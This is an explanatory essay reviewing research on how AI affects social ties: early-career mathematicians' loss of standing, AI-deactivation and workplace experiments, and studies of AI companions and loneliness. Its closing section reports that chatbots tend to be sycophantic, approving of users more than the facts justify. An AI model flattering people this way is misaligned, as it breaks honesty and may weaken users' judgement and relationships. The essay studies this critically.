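People can also keep their job while the skill behind it loses its value. Research mathematicians are an unusually clear case, because in 2026 AI began solving open problems that some of them had worked on for years. That autumn, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70 per cent said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.

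*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives more of the results. About 77 per cent of respondents felt less motivated to do research because of AI, and 10 per cent more motivated. If AI solved a problem they had worked on, 86 respondents would be very unhappy and six very happy. About 76 per cent also expected more difficulty getting a permanent post, so their reactions reflect both lost standing and ordinary worry about jobs and money.

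Respondents described the loss of standing more directly in their written answers. One felt that AI had "cheapened" papers that had taken countless hours. Another found it insulting that several professors had sent them AI-generated proofs to check, because this turned a collaborator into a "machine checker". That person still had the same post, pay and colleagues, but the colleagues now wanted something different from them. A friendly working relationship can become less rewarding even when nobody leaves it.

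For some, the lost standing had also begun to affect relationships. Several respondents had become reluctant to talk about unfinished work, since anyone who heard about a problem could ask an AI to solve it and publish first. One, who had loved sharing ideas, was now afraid to. In another case, a visiting student heard a research group present its work in progress, then privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. If such caution spreads, AI will have weakened ties by making a role less secure, without anyone losing a job or talking to a chatbot instead of a friend. One respondent expected mathematics to become "way lonelier", while another thought its social side might grow once machines did most of the problem-solving.

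The survey can't show how common any of this is. Brandenberger and colleagues describe it as an informal temperature check, not rigorous data collection. They distributed it through departments and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. They published about half of the written answers, chosen at random. The survey had no comparison group and did not measure depression, loneliness or life satisfaction. Respondents who said they might leave the profession may not do so. The answers may also understate how strongly people felt later, because almost everyone responded before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical results.

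Established mathematicians have less to lose from AI than students do. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) calls AI "a fantastic tool" for someone already established. A professor keeps tenure and credit for past theorems whatever AI does next, but a student still has to earn a reputation by doing work that AI may now do faster.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue in *Mathematics of the Future* that mathematicians should care less about who proved a theorem first and more about understanding, judgement and a shared mathematical culture. They want departments to consider talks, discussion and mentoring as well as papers when hiring. That would restore a role for mathematicians and give them more reason to meet. But mathematicians would need to want the new role, and one survey respondent thought a job reduced to explaining machines' proofs would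 not be very pleasant.

### How does this differ from a factory closure?

When a town's factory closes, its workers and many of their relatives are hurt at the same time. The occupations that AI affects are spread over many places, so an unemployed young designer probably has parents, friends and neighbours who still have work and can help her. The local shops and clubs also stay open. AI should therefore damage family and neighbourhood ties less than a factory closure does, unless the affected firms cluster in a few cities.

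She may still feel more alone. Unemployment tends to hurt less where it is common, and most of her friends are at work all day. Job losses this scattered are also harder to detect by comparing towns, as the studies of imports and robots did.

The age of the people affected matters as much as where they live. A 50-year-old factory worker may lose workmates of twenty years, while a graduate who isn't hired misses the ties she would have formed with colleagues, a mentor or perhaps a future partner. A survey that counts her friends before and after won't show this loss, so researchers would need to compare her with similar people who were hired.

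One mathematician in the survey found a mentor for the rest of the doctorate, and published a first paper, after an older student asked for help with some simple but tedious calculations. AI could now do those calculations, so the older student would have less reason to ask. Because fewer people are leaving their jobs, experienced workers may spend more time with their existing colleagues, but they will have fewer juniors to teach.

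AI could also affect marriage differently than Chinese imports did. Imports reduced marriage when they threatened men's factory jobs but increased it when they threatened women's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that women are on average more exposed to AI than men. If the same pattern held, AI would reduce marriage less than the loss of men's factory jobs did, and might increase it. This prediction is weak because it depends on young office workers choosing partners the way people in factory towns did in the 1990s and 2000s.

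Young people entering the job market will also get less help from unemployment insurance, which seems to have softened the effect of robots but generally goes to people who have lost a job, not to those who never got one. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, wants governments to use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. According to Irwin and Brown, he puts this ahead of cash payments. Such jobs would give young people colleagues and a recognised role as well as a wage, though someone who had trained for years to prove theorems might still feel the loss of that career.

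## Does using AI for ordinary tasks reduce contact with other people?

People who keep their jobs may still lose some contact with their colleagues. Suppose a junior accountant doesn't know how to record a lease. A few years ago she would have asked the woman at the next desk, who would have explained it, complained about the client and perhaps suggested lunch. Now she asks an AI assistant and gets an answer in ten seconds. The assistant has replaced a conversation with her colleague, even though she wasn't looking for company or trying to avoid anyone.

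The opposite prediction is also reasonable. If the assistant saves her half an hour a day, she can go home earlier and spend that time eating with her children. If she also has two fewer five-minute conversations with colleagues, her total contact rises by twenty minutes a day while her ties at work weaken, and a study that measured only total contact would not detect the weaker ties.

### Television and the internet

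The political scientist Robert Putnam made the best-known case that home technology displaces contact with other people. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), he documented a fall in Americans' civic engagement and trust that began in the 1960s and sped up in the 1990s. He guessed that television and other electronic entertainment explained perhaps a quarter of the decline. But people with little else to do in the evening may watch more television, so a correlation between viewing and staying at home doesn't establish which caused the other.

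The economist Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in a 2009 study of Indonesian villages, where mountains block some television and radio signals. Villagers with better reception watched and listened more, took part in fewer social activities and said they trusted others less. Better reception was not linked to worse village government, as measured by discussion at meetings and corruption in road projects.

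Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022), in *Broadband Internet and social capital*, used a similar accident of geography in Britain. Early broadband ran over copper telephone wires, and the signal weakened with distance from the local exchange. Engineers had laid out the network in the 1930s, when distance made no difference to a phone call. Once broadband spread, people who lived 1.8 kilometres closer to the exchange became 4.7 per cent less likely to take part in civic organisations and 7.8 per cent less likely to join in groups such as volunteering associations. Their relationships with friends did not clearly change.

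A study of East Germany found that internet use had no significant effect on social capital. Geraci and colleagues suggest that Germans used the internet more for community affairs and keeping in touch, while the British used it more for entertainment and shopping. If so, a technology's effect on social contact depends partly on how people use it.

In "Internet Paradox" (1998), the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues followed 169 people during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more talked less with their families, had smaller social circles and became lonelier and more depressed. When the researchers returned to the group three years later, the harm had faded. A new group of users mostly benefited, though introverts and people with little support did worse. Any harm found in early studies of AI could also fade as people get used to the technology.

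### Two weeks without AI

Kraut also worked on the most direct test of whether AI assistants displace contact. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

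Few participants used AI mainly for company. About 84 per cent said they used it most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3 per cent of the topics in the conversations they shared. The experiment therefore tests the effect of losing AI as a tool rather than as a companion. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a French experiment in which people who began having personal conversations with chatbots spent less time in person with friends and family.

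The table shows how the 14-day group changed compared with the one-day group, in standard deviations (a measure of how much people normally vary).

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | Narrowly not |
| Number of people dealt with each day | +0.15 | Yes |
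| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No, but the gap grew over the two weeks |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 | Yes |

The effect on loneliness is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.10 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group, where 50 per cent of people are less lonely, to a point where 46 per cent are. Neither the participants' emotional state nor their general psychological wellbeing clearly changed. Over two weeks, the measurable harm from using AI therefore seems to be to people's social lives and not to their overall mood.

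When people went without AI, their working hours hardly changed and their contact with others rose. These results count against the idea that people spend the time AI saves on each other, because losing AI should then have left them with more work and less time to socialise. But people could have put off difficult work for the two weeks, and the researchers did not report whether they got less done. Over a year, the postponed work might take up some of those extra evenings.

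### Why did loneliness fall?

People's accounts support the idea that using AI displaces contact with others, but only for some of them. In about 42 per cent of answers, people in the 14-day group described better social interactions. In about as many, they described little or no change, and in 9 per cent, worse or mixed interactions. In about 19 per cent, they said they had sought out more contact. They mentioned turning to a person for something they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues, in only about 8 per cent of answers. In 9 per cent, they mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they used their devices less.

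Participants' social lives may therefore have improved partly because they spent less time on screens overall. The experiment had no comparison group that gave up another type of website, such as online shopping, for two weeks. If such a group also became less lonely, less of the improvement could be attributed to giving up AI specifically.

Zhao and colleagues also ran an exploratory mediation analysis to check whether changes in people's social lives after one week helped explain their loneliness at the end of the two weeks. The indirect effect was −0.025 standard deviations through time spent socialising and −0.054 through satisfaction with social contact. These are about 25 and 55 per cent of the average effect on loneliness, respectively. The percentages are rough because the average effect covers the whole two weeks, not just the end. They also come from separate models, so adding them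 could count the same change twice.

The figure for time is more informative than the one for satisfaction, because being dissatisfied with one's social life is similar to being lonely. But its margin of error runs from −0.001 to −0.057, or from 1 to 58 per cent. An unrelated improvement in mood during the first week could also have made some people more sociable and less lonely.

When people gave up AI, how much their loneliness fell did not depend on how much time they had spent with it each day. If AI displaced contact just by taking up time, the heaviest users should have benefited most, so this is some evidence against that explanation. It is not evidence against displacement itself, because a ten-second answer from AI can replace a ten-minute conversation, and time spent with AI may therefore be a poor measure of the contact it displaces.

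Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the effect faded with experience, as it did in Kraut's research on the internet. But early users may differ from later ones in other ways, such as being more likely to work in technology or from home.

The follow-up result is harder to explain, because the 14-day group was still less lonely even though everyone could use AI again. They said they were using AI less than the one-day group, but account data from 326 people showed no clear difference. If AI use directly displaces contact, the benefit should shrink as people return to their old habits. Some may have kept new habits, such as ringing a sister for advice. The 14-day group also reported feeling more competent and autonomous then, so some may have just been pleased that they had managed without AI.

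### How far can the experiment be trusted?

All participants knew how long they had to give up AI, and they rated their own loneliness and counted their own contacts. A person who expects to become more sociable without ChatGPT may notice conversations they would otherwise have overlooked. The comparison group gave up AI for one day to reduce this problem, but one day feels very different from two weeks. The best evidence against this bias is that mood and general wellbeing did not improve, since people who wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported feeling better in every way. Reports from participants' friends or partners would be a better check.

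The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise, but studies that only just detect a small effect tend to overestimate it. If there were no real effect, a result this strong would occur by chance 2.8 per cent of the time. Loneliness was one of two outcomes the researchers had planned to test individually, and a simple correction for testing two would raise that figure to 5.6 per cent, just above the usual 5 per cent limit.

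About 74 per cent of the one-day group completed the main experiment's final survey, compared with 86 per cent of the 14-day group, who stood to earn an $80 bonus. If people in the one-day group whose social lives were improving became too busy to answer, the remaining answers would make the group look lonelier than it was, and giving up AI would appear to help even if it did nothing. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for dropout, but such adjustments rely on what researchers know about the people who left.

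In the 14-day group, 19 per cent of those who finished used AI when they had agreed not to, so the measured effect was probably smaller than complete abstinence would have produced.

All participants had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week. People who need AI to keep a job, or to write in a second language, would probably have refused. They might gain less contact from giving it up, or become more isolated. The result applies best to people who can do without AI fairly easily. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, helped pay the participants but had no part in designing or analysing the study.

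Despite these problems, the experiment is better evidence of cause than a survey showing that heavy AI users are lonelier. It gives moderate support to the view that ordinary AI use reduces contact a little. At two weeks, it was too short to show whether anyone lost a friend.

### Asking a colleague for help

People at work have a reason to talk to each other, so an AI assistant that answers their questions could replace many small exchanges. Bather and colleagues suspected that this explained why American workers who used AI for more tasks were lonelier. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested part of that idea with 248 American knowledge workers.

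Each participant read about ten situations at an imaginary company where a presentation was due that day. In some, they had done a task with AI, and in others alone. They rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. The researchers analysed 2,444 of these ratings.

Using AI lowered workers' intention to seek help by 0.24 points on average. The average would fall by about that much if one worker in four lowered their answer by a full point and the rest didn't change theirs. Workers also felt less inclined to involve the colleague in the task at all.

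The reduction was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, followed by feedback on a draft, at 0.26. It was smaller and not statistically significant for reassurance and finding information. Participants were least inclined to ask colleagues for information to begin with, so AI had less contact to displace. The accountant with a question about a lease may therefore be less typical than a designer who wants to brainstorm with someone.

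People's intentions to seek help depended more on whether colleagues could see the AI conversation than on whether the AI assisted with the task or did all of it. Intentions were 0.31 points lower when people used AI privately than when they used it in a shared workspace. Half the AI situations were private and half shared, so the average fall of 0.24 points implies a fall of about 0.39 for private use and about 0.09 for shared use.

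Participants explained that in a shared workspace, a colleague could see the background "without me having to explain it from scratch" and see that the person asking had already tried to solve the problem. After using AI privately, asking for help felt like "more of an imposition". If the same is true in real offices, employers could preserve some contact without giving up AI. But colleagues might then have to read long AI conversations before they could help, and could come to resent being asked.

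Chow and colleagues asked people what they would do but didn't measure their behaviour. A worker who rates a colleague's feedback at 3.7 instead of 3.9 may still ask for it. Fewer requests could also improve some relationships, because a colleague may be friendlier when interrupted five times a day instead of ten. The study shows a plausible first step towards weaker ties at work, but doesn't establish that the ties weaken.

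### Lonely without losing contact

An older set of experiments complicates the idea that AI makes workers lonely by reducing their contact with other people. Tang, Koopman and colleagues (2023), in *No Person Is an Island*, ran four studies with 794 people in Taiwan, Indonesia, the United States and Malaysia. In two of them, they randomly assigned employees to use AI as much as possible or to avoid it for three days. The first involved 120 property consultants in Indonesia, whose AI systems matched clients with homes and estimated prices. The second involved 294 employees of a Malaysian technology company, who used AI for work such as budgeting and allocating resources.

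In both experiments, the employees who used AI became lonelier but reported about as much contact with coworkers as those who avoided it. Tang and colleagues think that people half-consciously treat an AI system as a coworker, expect some social response from it and feel its absence when none comes. They acknowledge that they did not design the studies to test this against the simpler explanation that people missed human company. The similar levels of contact favour their account, though three days of self-reports could easily fail to detect a small drop in contact.

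If they are right, using AI at work would make people lonely more by affecting them directly than by weakening their social ties. This fits the weak correlation between loneliness and isolation in the UK Biobank data.

Employees who used AI also wanted more company, and in both experiments employees who wanted more company helped their coworkers more. But the employees who used AI did not clearly help more overall. Loneliness was also linked to insomnia, though in Malaysia the two groups slept about equally well. Feeling bad after three days does not necessarily lead to lasting harm.

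Tang and colleagues found surprisingly large effects on loneliness. Using AI raised it by about 1.2 standard deviations in Indonesia and 0.5 in Malaysia, whereas Zhao and colleagues found an effect of 0.10 in the opposite direction. Much of the difference may arise because Tang and colleagues asked people about loneliness just after telling them to work with or without AI. They had not registered their designs in advance, and they collected the data in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT. Their participants used software that was much less humanlike than today's assistants.

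Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *No man is an island* that service robots with more social presence reduced loneliness among tourism and hospitality employees, partly because the employees built a rapport with them. Employees could therefore feel less lonely even if they talked to colleagues the same amount as before, or less.

### Did stronger communities lose fewer people?

Programmers have long answered strangers' questions on websites, and these sites offer a rough test of whether social ties act as a buffer. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) compared two of them, Stack Overflow and Reddit, after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Stack Overflow is mainly for technical questions and answers. Reddit hosts discussion groups on many of the same topics, and earlier research had found its programming groups more sociable.

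Burtch and colleagues used traffic to other popular websites to predict how many visitors Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT. By March 2023, the site had about a million fewer visitors a day than predicted, a shortfall of roughly 12 per cent of its earlier traffic. People also asked fewer questions there, especially about widely used programming languages that ChatGPT handled well. Posting in comparable Reddit groups did not detectably fall, which the researchers attributed to the groups' social bonds.

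That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers did not measure whether members knew or liked each other, and the two websites also differ in what people post. Stack Overflow discourages chat and opinion, so most posts there were the kind of question a chatbot can answer. On Reddit, people also share news, argue about tools and ask for career advice. Suppose 40 of every 100 posts in a Reddit group were technical questions and ChatGPT replaced a tenth of them. Total posts would fall by only 4 per cent, which researchers could easily miss, even if the members were strangers to one another.

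A fairer test of whether social bonds act as a buffer would compare Reddit groups that discuss the same topics in the same way but differ in how often the same members reply to each other. If the groups with more repeated exchanges lost fewer technical questions, social bonds would be a more convincing explanation.

Researchers also disagree about who left Stack Overflow. Burtch and colleagues found that the people still asking questions had older accounts on average, which suggests that newcomers turned to ChatGPT first. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found a larger fall in activity, about 25 per cent, but the decline was similar among experienced and inexperienced users (*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, 2024). Later research from the University of Auckland, described in MITSMR Middle East's *Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger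 AI Knowledge Problem*, found that highly skilled contributors were also withdrawing.

If newcomers left first, they may have lost chances to find a collaborator or hear of a job by asking good questions in public. Experienced programmers need those chances less because they already have colleagues and a reputation. If experts are leaving too, beginners who prefer to ask a person will find fewer people able to help. Neither loss necessarily makes anyone unhappy, and some beginners may be relieved to avoid a curt reply from a stranger, but nobody in these studies asked them how they felt.

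## Do AI companions relieve loneliness or displace human contact?

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. It might comfort a lonely person much as a friend would, take up time they would have spent talking to a friend, or do both. For example, a man who talks to a companion on Friday nights may feel better within 15 minutes but be lonelier months later because he has stopped going to the pub.

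### How many people use AI for company?

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults chosen to resemble the national population. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Most used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and few used apps designed for companionship.

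Figures for young Americans' use of AI companions and chatbots depend heavily on whether the question is about any use or about seeking support. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which about three-quarters of teenagers had used an AI companion. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites figures that 12 per cent of teenagers and over 20 per cent of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support. The first figure may include teenagers who once acted out a battle with a cartoon character but never sought support from a companion.

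People may also not think of their own use as companionship. Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* describes a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to chatbots with invented personalities. Just under 12 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using it. But about half described the chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and more than 80 per cent of the conversations that users shared with the researchers focused on emotional and social support.

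People who use AI companions are lonelier than other people. In a French survey by the research centre CRÉDOC, 40 per cent of these users felt lonely always or often, compared with 18 per cent of everyone else. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, or chatbots may make people lonelier, so researchers have turned to experiments.

### Fifteen minutes with a companion

The results most favourable to companions come from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, they randomly assigned people recruited online to spend 15 minutes talking to a friendly chatbot, messaging another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. The table shows how lonely people felt on a scale from 0 to 100.

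| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 (change not significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by about seven points, as much as another person did. But the groups were small, and the other person was a stranger typing on the same website. The researchers also asked everyone to avoid other social activity during the 15-minute session, so the chatbot could not have displaced time with people they knew.

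In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 only answered questions about their loneliness. The companion users' average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, several points below the comparison group's. But they began their sessions about as lonely as that group, so there is little sign that the relief lasted until the next day.

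Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and at least as fast among people who only answered the daily questions. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the questions may have felt caring. If so, researchers who only measure lonely people before and after they use a chatbot could mistake the effect of the questions for an effect of the chatbot.

Another of their experiments helps to explain why AI companions relieve loneliness. They gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, an efficient but unemotional assistant reduced it by 2.1, and a chatbot limited to arithmetic, units and grammar had no effect. Users of the companion felt much more "heard", and this explained more of the difference than how competent the chatbot seemed. Software can therefore provide some of what people get from a close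 relationship, at least for a while.

### Does it matter how warm the chatbot is?

Two four-week experiments compared different kinds of AI with each other. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two styles of voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

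Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season might have caused them.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier and socialised less, even after the researchers allowed for their starting levels. Participants chose how long to talk, so this finding doesn't show that longer use made them lonelier or less social. A breakup in the second week, for example, could lead someone to see fewer people, feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. Outcomes differed very little between voices and topics. Those differences are also hard to interpret, because the analysis adjusted for time spent talking, which depended on the voice and topic.

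Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal calculations of an AI model to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to sounding very eager for friendship. The 2,028 participants each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional matters or British politics.

Warmth made no clear difference to a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. The estimated benefit was 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10, so any average effect, good or bad, was small. Warmth did not affect emotional health either. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

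Participants nevertheless became more attached to the AI. Compared with people who had a colder version, those with a warmer one felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100, and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But although they found the AI 11 points more engaging at first, the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation.

Kirk and colleagues worry that some people come to want the AI more while liking it less, as can happen with gambling. They found this pattern in 23 per cent of participants, but about a quarter of people would show it if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random, so that figure alone is not alarming. The comparison between groups is more informative, because the pattern was more common among people who discussed emotional matters with a warm AI than among those who discussed politics with a cold one, by about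 one person in every 11.

Growing attachment to an AI could eventually weaken human ties if people spend time with it instead of with their friends. Kirk and colleagues found no sign of that, but ten minutes a day with an AI for a month may be too little to displace much human contact.

### A chatbot, a word game or a fellow student

To test whether companions are better or worse than another activity, researchers need a comparison group that does that activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either messaging Replika, a popular companion, or playing word games. The companion had no clear effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With only about 90 people in each group, however, the study would probably have missed an effect as small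 as the one Zhao and colleagues found when they had people give up AI assistants, which was a 0.10 standard deviation drop in loneliness.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted company more at the start tended to see the chatbot as more human. Those who saw it as more human reported a larger effect on their relationships with family and friends. The measure combined good and bad effects, so this result does not show that lonely people suffered. The measure also relied on people's own judgement, and they may not know how the chatbot affected their relationships.

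The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study by Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the university, and her colleagues. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some messaged "Sam", a chatbot designed to act as an ideal supportive friend. Others messaged a randomly chosen fellow first-year student, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

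Only the students who messaged another student became less lonely. Talking to Sam, the chatbot, did no more for loneliness than writing in a journal, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show understanding in return when they were messaging a person. Li thinks the chatbot may not have reduced loneliness because it didn't let students care for someone else and so feel that they mattered.

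A simpler explanation is that students with a human partner may have become less lonely because they had made a friend, while nobody who talked to Sam had. Their partner was a fellow student they could meet in person, and they were the most likely to keep up the messages after the study. The two explanations are hard to separate because most friendships involve both giving support and expecting to meet again.

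This experiment is also one of the few restoration tests in which people gained company without gaining a job. Starting university often takes people away from old friends, and daily messages from a stranger relieved some of the resulting loneliness. That supports the claim that contact matters independently of having a recognised role, although the experiment measured loneliness rather than how well the students' lives were going.

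### A month of personal conversations in France

The largest experiment, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), found harm. It asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a comparison group carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov, 12,365 people took part, about half in each group.

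People who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the comparison group. They also ate more dinners alone and met friends and family less often. Yet they found their conversations with AI pleasant. People would probably decide whether to keep using a companion by how the conversations feel, which on this evidence is a poor guide to how it affects them.

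A large experiment can find a statistically clear effect on loneliness that makes little difference to most people. The *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) aims for a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. An increase in loneliness of that size would take someone from being lonelier than 50 per cent of the group to being lonelier than about 52 per cent.

The same plan describes two ways the conversations could do harm. In one, AI becomes a convenient substitute for other people, so users make less effort to see them. In the other, daily talk about personal matters keeps people's attention on their problems. The extra dinners eaten alone fit substitution, but someone who has spent half an hour going over a quarrel with her sister may also not feel like going out. Dwelling on the quarrel would then have made her lonelier, and less sociable as a result.

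A comparison group that wrote about personal matters every day would have helped distinguish these explanations. If writing raised loneliness as much as talking to AI did, the problem would be dwelling on one's troubles. The British experiment somewhat supports that idea, because people who discussed emotional matters with an AI did slightly worse than those who discussed politics with one.

Participants also knew which group they were in, and some may have expected AI to make them lonely. They reported both their feelings and their number of dinners themselves, but expectation is less likely to change a count of dinners than a rating of loneliness. The dinner counts are therefore the better evidence that AI displaced some human contact. The result is also consistent with the American experiment in which people gave up AI assistants and saw others more.

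### Why do the experiments disagree?

The experiments answered different questions, as the table shows.

| Experiment | What people did instead | Length | When the researchers measured loneliness | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Other activities, or only a survey | 15 minutes or a week | Straight after talking | Less lonely |
| Li and colleagues | Journal or messages to a student | Two weeks | Day 15 | Same as the journal, worse than a student |
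| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | Three weeks | Weekly | No clear effect |
| Kirk and colleagues | Talked to a colder AI | Four weeks | At the end | No clear effect of warmth |
| Fang and colleagues | Used ChatGPT another way | Four weeks | At the end | Can't be isolated |
| Fréget and colleagues | Carried on as usual | Four weeks | At the end | Lonelier |

Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure loneliness at different times, so differing results can all be correct. Suppose a woman's loneliness is 40 out of 100 when she opens the app each evening and 33 when she closes it, but returns to 40 by morning. De Freitas and colleagues would record a fall of seven points every day, while a researcher who surveyed her at the end of the month would record no change. If the app had also led her to skip a weekly dinner with a friend, her score might have risen to 42 by then.

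The results depend just as much on what the companion is compared with. It does well when the alternative is sitting alone for 15 minutes, but badly when the alternative is a friendly stranger. Neither comparison shows what happens when someone adds a chatbot to their normal life, where it might replace television one night and a phone call another. Only the French experiment compared the chatbot with whatever people would otherwise have done, so it gives the most relevant answer for the general population.

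That answer may not apply to people who seek out companions. The French researchers told people to hold personal conversations that many of them would not otherwise have had. A woman with a husband and a busy social life has little to gain from such conversations and more contact to lose. Someone who downloads a companion because he has nobody to talk to could respond differently. But surveys of existing users may overstate the benefit, because people the app didn't help may already have deleted it.

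The answer also depends on which outcome is measured. Li's students were in a better mood after talking to the chatbot but did not become less lonely, and participants in the British experiment grew attached but did not become better connected. A company that judges its companion by how people feel after each conversation would consider it a success in every one of these studies that measured those feelings.

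### What happens over a year?

No experiment has lasted longer than about a month, so evidence on longer-term effects comes from studies that follow people who choose how much to use AI. Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Its two measures of people's social lives gave different results.

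People who began using chatbots more for company later became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not clearly make them less connected.

If displacement works by weakening people's relationships, it should show up most clearly on the broader measure. That measure showed no clear effect, which is mild evidence against displacement. But it was also the more stable of the two, and a year may be too short for it to change much. Answers to a single question can change faster, though they also reflect passing moods. The researchers called their analysis exploratory and urged caution.

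Zhang and colleagues studied displacement more directly by surveying 1,182 users of Character.AI and questioning 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that reduced in-person contact mainly explained the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing.

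Their figures do not support the claim that AI harms people mainly by dissolving social ties. More intensive use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and each standard deviation of contact was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.024. The remaining direct association between intensive use and wellbeing was −0.06, so in-person contact accounts for about 28 per cent of the total. The share was similar, around 30 per cent, when the researchers measured use by how far people treated the chatbot as a companion or how much they confided in it.

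Zhang and colleagues emphasised contact because the indirect association, which runs through contact, was statistically significant and the direct one was not. But a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no direct association. On a rough calculation, the direct association could lie anywhere between about −0.13 and just above 0, so contact could explain as little as a sixth of the link or all of it. The best single estimate is that contact explains less than a third.

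Even that share depends on the assumption that chatbot use reduced in-person contact, which then lowered wellbeing. The researchers asked about in-person contact only at the second survey, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen. Someone who has worked night shifts for ten years might see few people, talk to chatbots during his breaks and not be very happy. He would add to the apparent evidence for displacement even if the chatbot had replaced nobody. Low wellbeing could also lead people to stay at home and talk to chatbots. On the other hand, one rough question about time spent with others may understate how much contact matters.

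The association is also small. People who used the chatbots one standard deviation more than average had wellbeing about 0.08 standard deviations lower on average. 63 per cent of the original users did not complete the second survey, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and used the chatbots less intensively than those who dropped out. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured, but could not adjust for any others.

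None of these studies measured how AI companions affect the people their users would otherwise talk to. If a man talks to a companion instead of ringing his brother, the brother loses a conversation too, even if he has never used a chatbot. Surveys of users would miss the brother's loneliness. This could make displacement by companions more harmful than displacement by the telephone or social media, which still connect people to each other.

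### When AI flatters its users

A companion could also damage relationships without reducing contact. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and approving of their actions more than the facts justify. Friends are usually less accommodating. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people who get used to constant approval become less satisfied with human company.

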